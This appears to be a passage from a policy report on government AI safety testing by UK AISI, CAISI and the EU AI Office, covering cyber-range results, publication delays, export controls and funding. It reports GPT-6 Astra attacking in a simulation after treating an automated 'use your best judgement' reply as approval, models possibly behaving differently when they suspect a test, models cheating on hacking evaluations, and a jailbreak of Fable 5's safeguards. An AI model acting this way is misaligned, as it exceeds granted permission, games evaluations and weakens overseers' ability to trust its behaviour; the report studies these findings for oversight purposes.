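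GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Developers might find this more useful than the headline percentage, because it suggests that some of the attacks might not have happened if the reply had been "no".

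In its safety overview, OpenAI judged the same model more favorably, describing GPT-6 Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in the rare situations that matter most to a security agency. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while UK AISI designed its test around a situation in which earlier models had misbehaved.

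The institute considered its test's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could raise or lower the figure, because a model might be more careful when it suspects a test or more reckless when it thinks nobody can be hurt. UK AISI published its findings on September 28, which was 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

### Zero Energy

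The Last Ones had become too easy for the best models by the summer of 2026, so UK AISI built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models released that year solved it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

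Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier networks, it has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

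A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models succeeded in every run, so their success rates don't show which is better, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the Wilson interval for the true success rate starts at about 76%.

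An error in the network's setup gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. Sol presumably had the same access and still failed, so the error weakens the comparison between models less than it weakens the claim that they can break into such a network from outside. The institute had also turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alerts.

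Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended company, but he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (*UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

The institute published on December 1. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier and that the company said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version.

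### When the results came out

The table shows the delay between each model's release and the first detailed report by the institute that tested it. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, so its delay is measured from the announcement.

| Model | Tester | Tested before release | Report published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both | Yes | November 19, 2024 | 28 |
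| o1 | Both | Yes | December 18, 2024 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | No | September 30, 2025 | About 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | No | December 12, 2025 | 36 |
| Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Yes | April 2026 | 13 or fewer |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | No | May 1, 2026 | Unknown |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | No | July 2026 | At least 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Both | No | July 23, 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Yes | September 28, 2026 | 25 |
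| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Yes | December 1, 2026 | About 14 |

Institutes with early access to models have not published their findings early. They may have told developers and ministers what they found before release, but the public had to wait, sometimes about as long as it did for a report on a Chinese model that nobody in government had seen in advance.

### CAISI's "more than 40" evaluations

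On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". The figure includes tests done after models were released and may include some of the "other research" that the announcement mentions.

By then, CAISI and its predecessor appear to have published only five reports on particular models, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the three early DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. More than 30 evaluations remain unpublished. Some of them concern unreleased models, whose developers would have had good reason to object to publication.

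CAISI has not said publicly what counts as one evaluation. A chart in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro uses results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. If running a model through a standard set of benchmarks counts, CAISI could have reached 40 evaluations without studying many models closely. If each evaluation involved weeks of work by specialists, 40 would be impressive for a center with $10 million a year. UK AISI reported research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, its nearest equivalent figure, but this counts systems rather than evaluations and cannot be compared directly with CAISI's number.

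CAISI sometimes publishes results on American models as comparison columns in its reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, contains scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters disabled. CAISI released that report and the one on Kimi K3 after June 2026, when the administration reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments. Either the ban did not cover Chinese models or someone made exceptions for them.

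### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the most about open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run the public benchmarks that CAISI used. CAISI itself reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. It also disclosed that its mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so another laboratory would know to use the prompt.

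The private tests are harder to check. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not released it, and its disagreement with DeepSeek and Z.ai over how good their models are depends heavily on that test. Even on public benchmarks, CAISI's scores can differ for reasons outsiders cannot see. In its own report, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the 41-task ExploitBench, while the joint report on Kimi K3 gives the same model 24%. The difference is small but larger than chance would usually produce, and neither report explains it.

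Outsiders cannot repeat UK AISI's tests of closed American models, because the public versions have their filters on. AISI has published a paper describing The Last Ones and a technical report on Zero Energy, but readers still have to trust that the successes were genuine, and AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. It says its staff manually read the transcripts for every capability result it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in those results.

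There is more outside evidence about the July incident than about UK AISI's ordinary tests. OpenAI gave its own account, which also counted two actions by its model. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its rules. UK AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. No comparable check exists for CAISI's unpublished evaluations, since outsiders do not know which models most of them covered.

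## Reporting results and acting on them

The effect of a government test depends on whether the results reach the developer, other agencies, the public or a foreign institute. During 2026 the U.S. government kept more of the results from the public. In June it also forced two Anthropic models off the market, apparently without citing any government test.

### Who can use a finding

Developers can usually act fastest. If testers find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the launch. It can also fix the model for every user at once after release if the model runs on computers it controls, but not if it has published the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter for its Fable 5 model in less than three weeks.

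Other agencies can prepare for a model even if they can't change it. A security agency can warn hospitals and power companies about the kinds of flaws it is good at finding, and a purchasing agency can refuse to buy the model. An export order can take effect within hours, while replacing vulnerable equipment across a power grid may take months or years. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

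The public usually learns of a result last, one to six weeks after the model's release in most cases with known dates. Even a late report can help a company choose between two models and let researchers check the test for mistakes. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that if a business's AI system fails, an independent evaluation helps the business work out whether the fault lies in the model or in its own installation.

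A foreign institute can repeat a test, compare methods and brief its own ministers. Institutes can do this fastest when two of them test a model together, as the American and British teams did for NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, because neither has to wait for the other's report. The British institute can give an American developer a second opinion if the developer and both governments give it access to the model, but it cannot stop the release.

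### Fixes that followed tests

The clearest public examples of tests leading to product changes come from 2025. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. NIST reported that CAISI had identified security issues in both companies' advanced systems. The companies then made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's joint research and evaluations with UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the collaboration as a way to build more secure AI systems.

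The UK AI Security Institute says it does this work to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Its testers include specialists in attacking machine-learning models, and they work closely with the companies. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that the institute's update highlighted the deep access developers had provided to their systems.

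The companies and the institutes both had a reason to publicize a success, since it made the companies look responsible and let the institutes show that their work was useful. But a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own product, so the basic claim that testing found weaknesses is credible.

Outside testers can also get security faults fixed more easily than other problems they find. The developer can repeat the attack to confirm that it works, make a change, and ask the testers to try again. A finding that a model is too good at hacking is much harder to act on, because the same ability may help customers find bugs in their own software. The developer then has to decide who may use the model and for what, and a better filter may solve only part of the problem.

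### Whether a finding has delayed a release

There appears to be no public case in which a finding by CAISI or UK AISI delayed a model's release. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the White House, citing the model's advanced capabilities, asked OpenAI to limit the release to a few government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the "long-term default". It released the model publicly on July 9.

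Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay GPT-5.6 and then approve it, though a CAISI test may have contributed to what officials knew about the model's capabilities.

Developers may also have postponed launches after private feedback without saying so publicly. A company that disclosed such a delay would reveal a weakness in its model and perhaps its launch schedule. The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that tests never cause delays, but it leaves people outside government with no case to examine.

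### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. A U.S. official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

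The letter covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Read literally, the order also covered the British testers who had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

The department used an "is informed" letter, an export-law tool that lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately, with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet it restricted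 access for people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Export law probably does not reach this far. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. That could cover an engineer who handles the model's weights, but an ordinary user only sends a question and gets an answer. The bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, as Rozenshtein notes, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

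The department could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology inside it, because a foreign company can collect enough answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the rule on exports inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

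The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had provided only verbal evidence and that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

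Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model found several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers very little they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and no government tester appears to have published a check of it.

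The public justification for the order includes no government test results. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said that the U.S. government, UK AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director at the time reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence and attributes the order to a struggle among people with access to the president.

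CAISI's tests had a clearer role in restoring access. On June 26 the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The group had about 100 members, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted its controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

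By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which makes Fable 5 less useful to the people who defend networks.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. CAISI does not appear to have published its verdict, so the only public account of it comes from Anthropic, the company whose safeguards it tested.

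A full evaluation played so small a part in the order partly because the department acted three days after the models' release, and a careful test can take a month. Officials who move that quickly will usually have to rely on a demonstration or an existing test, and they need a way to judge how serious the findings are. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison is right, but it might score higher on ease because it required little more than a plain request.

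The end of the dispute also looked more like licensing than the voluntary process in Trump's June 2 order. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to a Financial Times account relayed by Engadget, he told the company in a letter that it had agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and significant computing power. CAISI could use the computing power, but it would then depend partly on a company it tests.

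Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, but that this order did not meet that standard. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports a related complaint from five Democratic senators, who argued on August 3 that sudden and unexplained restrictions could push customers toward Chinese open-weight models. This risk is real, because a business that loses a model without warning may prefer one it can download and keep.

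### How reporting became more secret

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details of CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials had ordered the removal.

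The same article, which again relies on unnamed people, is the main source for the halt to CAISI's publications. In June, shortly after Trump signed the executive order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross's work and said the administration was "working closely together", but she did not address the instruction in her quoted reply.

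According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were upset because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House memorandum on national security, published around the same time, named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. CAISI kept testing models internally.

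The publishing halt did not prevent CAISI's July reports on Chinese models, but it has lasted longer than its stated purpose might suggest. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the testing framework was ready by August 1, but in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. Putting the order into effect may involve more than writing the framework, but nobody has announced when the halt will end.

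Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing its reports, according to the Associated Press. The five senators' letter that month was about limits on access to models and the new framework. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The White House did not publish the framework either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say whether one had taken place. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but without the results, outsiders can't tell what the review produced.

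The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, urged the White House to release the framework's text. A coalition of groups from the left and right did the same, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. In another letter that autumn, a Democrat and a Republican asked the administration for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

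The Protect Democracy Project, another nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* based its report of the refusal on the office's letter to the nonprofit rather than on anonymous accounts.

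That month the Associated Press also reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

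### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Some results should stay secret, at least for a time. A report that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards could help attackers until the developer fixes the problem, and test questions lose their value once public. Results on hacking may also have strategic value. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework is useful mainly because it gives the government an early look at new capabilities, which could help with both cyberattacks and defenses.

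The same article suggests that the White House may have little to hide because the science of AI safety testing is still so immature. That is plausible, but if the framework contains few sensitive methods, the case for withholding it is weaker, because officials could publish most of it at little risk.

A closer relationship with the White House could also help CAISI. The center tested Fable 5 but seems to have had little say in the order against it. If its staff spoke regularly to the president's advisers, their findings might arrive before a decision. Some people told the Associated Press that the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and it is short of both.

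Critics fear that the same relationship will let officials change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but outsiders would have trouble discovering such a change because they could not compare the final report with the original data. An informal reporting line makes this harder, since it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

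CAISI was never fully independent of the president, because it belongs to a department whose secretary he appoints. But NIST's management stood between CAISI's scientists and the White House, and the scientists could publish their methods. Publication gives testers some protection against political pressure, because an official who wants to soften a finding has to worry about researchers who can read the report and rerun the public parts of the test.

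Secrecy can also mislead people even when every published result is accurate. In July 2026 CAISI released detailed assessments of Chinese models but no equivalent reports on new American ones. Because the government had published more about the Chinese models, a reader could easily conclude that they had more problems.

Companies have their own reasons to want clearer rules. Stan reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, which gives an advantage to the big companies that know its terms. Homeland Security News Wire argues that people may also suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or that the government restricted a model because it disliked the developer. The Anthropic order invited the second suspicion. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking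 abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against a company he had already banished from the Pentagon.

The critics have the stronger argument about the framework and basic results. Officials can withhold working attacks and test questions while publishing the definition of a covered model, the date of a test, the version tested and the main scores. UK AISI has published scores for several powerful American models without giving readers the means to repeat its attacks. CAISI could issue a public report with a classified annex, the format the senators requested for their own answer.

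## How institutes abroad do the same work

The UK AI Security Institute does the same kind of testing as CAISI with much more money. Neither institute can make a company cooperate. The European Union's AI Office can legally demand access to a model, but it has fewer specialists than the UK institute and does not appear to have completed a formal evaluation. Most other national institutes write guidance, fund research or test models that are already public.

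### The British budget and staff

In June 2026, AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year, about eight times CAISI's by the Associated Press's count. It had more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams.

Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year, that would last a little over three and a half years, so it is probably funding for several years rather than a second source of money. Knowing its budget that far ahead lets an institute start work that will not produce results for a year or two.

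The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported on October 24, 2026 that Britain's institute would get an additional £120 million. Chancellor John Healey confirmed the sum in the Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Neither article gives the period the money covers. The funding would raise the annual budget by about 60%, to £106 million, if spread over three years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one.

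The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit could relieve the institute of some emergency work, but it will also compete with the institute for many of the same recruits.

The institute has priority access to public computing programs worth more than £1.5 billion, but its share of them is unclear. Public supercomputers are also of limited use for testing closed models, because those models usually run on their developers' machines. They probably help more with open-weight models and the institute's own research.

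Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that Britain's institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. In June 2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who also advised the prime minister on AI and had previously led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

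Britain put people from the tested companies in charge of the testing, while the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The concern about bias applies in Britain too, but a tester who also advises the prime minister can get a finding to the top of government quickly, which CAISI has struggled to do.

The British institute has also had turnover. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June, and by September Henry de Zoete had the job. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but by October *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) described him as the former chief scientist. With a team of more than 100, the institute can absorb a departure like that more easily than CAISI could.

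### What the extra money buys

The British institute spends part of its money on a wider range of work. CAISI's testing concentrates on hacking, chemistry, biology and the security of agents. The British institute works on hacking and safeguards too, but it also studies whether models can carry out AI research by themselves, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade human control. Some of its work, such as research on how society can cope with widespread AI, has little to do with testing new models. The eight-to-one ratio therefore probably overstates the difference in testing capacity.

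The institute also funds outside research and had more than £15 million for grants in June 2026. Its Alignment Project supports work on making AI systems behave as intended. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the project, and Microsoft and others added support.

OpenAI is thus paying into a program run by the body that tests its models. The money is for research grants, so the institute would not directly lose any testers if it published a harsh report on an OpenAI model. But OpenAI could still decline to renew its pledge. The institute would be in a stronger position if it kept its testing staff out of decisions about the fund.

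The British institute also reports its findings to the public faster and more fully than CAISI does. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI has published no comparable report on an American model since 2024.

The British government is less open about which models the institute tests. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether it had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months earlier he had given a total of over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but without a list, outsiders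 cannot tell which important models the institute missed.

Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) has also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. It complained to de Zoete on September 7 that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away at their party conferences. A body that depends on confidential relationships with companies needs oversight, though slow replies to one committee do not show that the institute avoids it.

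Money also pays for harder tests, but they don't stay hard for long. The UK institute said that Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, "was solved the first time we used it" (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

### British testers and American models

Britain has the world's best-funded testing agency, but that funding does not guarantee access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies and relies on their goodwill. In October 2025, Narayan answered a question about making the testing mandatory by describing it as a "voluntary collaboration".

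Companies benefit from taking part because the institute's skilled attackers test their models for free, and have found dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing.

That position weakened in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organizations got access, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

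American officials were part of the reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked that U.S. authorities be the first to test new models, according to a Politico account in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and described this as its policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so either the policy had exceptions or the American tests finished in time.

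The request should not have come as a complete surprise. In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, had described Washington's first look at covered models and the shutdown of Anthropic's models as signs that governments were starting to treat access to AI as a national security matter.

Washington reversed its position in October and again allowed American developers to share unreleased models with the institute, The Business Times reported on October 11, citing The Telegraph (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping the talks (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation of models, but said a country relying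 on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

Narayan was right to be cautious, because nothing in the reports of the reversal suggests a treaty or contract, so another administration official could make the same request next year. Britain's strongest protection is probably the quality of its testers, since American companies and agencies also lose something when the institute stops looking for flaws in their models.

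Britain could require companies to submit any model they sell there. According to Butcher, the amendments that Narayan was due to announce in October would instead tighten the requirement for critical infrastructure companies to report AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about attacks on power stations and hospitals, but the amendments would not require companies to submit unreleased models.

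### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch. It enforces the sections of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. All providers of these models have to document them, and providers of the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risk" according to the Act, have further duties.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking,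 harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. That list is much broader than the cyber threshold in the American order.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Separate rules that took effect that day require chatbots to identify themselves and companies to label deepfakes, but they have little to do with testing frontier models.

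Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through the model's ordinary interface or deeper access, including to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to fix a problem. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

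A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. CAISI and the British institute have no comparable power to impose fines.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. This makes sense for a small office, because a company that cooperates will explain its model much better than one that answers through lawyers. The threat of a fine should also make these talks more productive than those in Washington or London.

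### What companies report to Brussels, and when

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for providers to comply with the Act. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that don't still have to meet the Act's requirements some other way. Meta declined to sign. (A separate code on labeling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, which can make the first one look more popular than it is.)

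Under the code, a company writes a safety framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For each model, it prepares a Model Report covering the model's abilities, the company's tests and safeguards, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company should send this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, provided the company submits an interim report first. The full report on a model launched on Monday, September 7, 2026 could therefore have arrived as late as September 28.

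The code has shorter deadlines for serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

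None of this amounts to approval before release. The provider does not have to wait for the office to read the report, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The office's own evaluations will therefore normally come after release. They can still matter for closed models, because the Commission can act on these models while people are using them.

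The law also has a gap for models that companies do not offer in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could argue that it has not placed the model on the EU market and that the AI Office therefore has no right to examine it. If that argument holds, the Act may apply last to the models that most worry European security officials.

### Who does the evaluating in Europe

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff as of about June 2026. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The unit is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff, and it has to enforce a law as well as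 run tests.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the nonprofit Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement it will face. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. Lawfare adds that the Digital Omnibus, which delays other parts of the AI Act, does not directly affect the office's powers over these models.

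The office can draw on outside experts for advice on what to test, but it still needs staff to run the tests. The Commission said in August 2026 that the office's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts had recently held its first meeting. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the office's lead scientific adviser and will support its work on testing models.

Forkast (2026) reported that the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on August 29 and had issued no fines by early September. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed the number of providers. If it is right, the safety unit has little more than one person for each provider whose answers it must read.

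No Article 92 evaluation appears to be public. The best-known European tests of 2026 are by a different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on September 10 that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had offered the agency access in late May, but months of argument over its type and scope followed, and American restrictions on foreign users added to the delay. ENISA got the model about three months after its release and did not get Mythos 5.1.

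OpenAI was quicker, and ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. Both tests therefore began after release, although the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra beforehand without any legal power.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate models, while Article 55 sets out developers' duties, so Punto Informatico seems wrong to describe ENISA's access as one of the first uses of Article 55. A Commission spokesperson credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which sounds more like a negotiated agreement. The new powers may still have helped indirectly, since Virkkunen had said that access would become mandatory from August where necessary, and Anthropic handed over the model about five weeks after that date.

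It is too early to say that European law has failed to bring access. By December 2026 the office had held its powers for only a few months, and regulators rarely issue a formal order to a large company so soon. But Britain's experience suggests that a good working relationship can get testers access to a model before release, while the AI Act mainly guarantees access afterwards.

### Seven other national institutes

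Several other governments have set up institutes since 2024, usually inside an existing agency or university. They mostly do some combination of testing, writing guidance and funding research. None of the seven below appears to have published a pre-release test of a leading American model.

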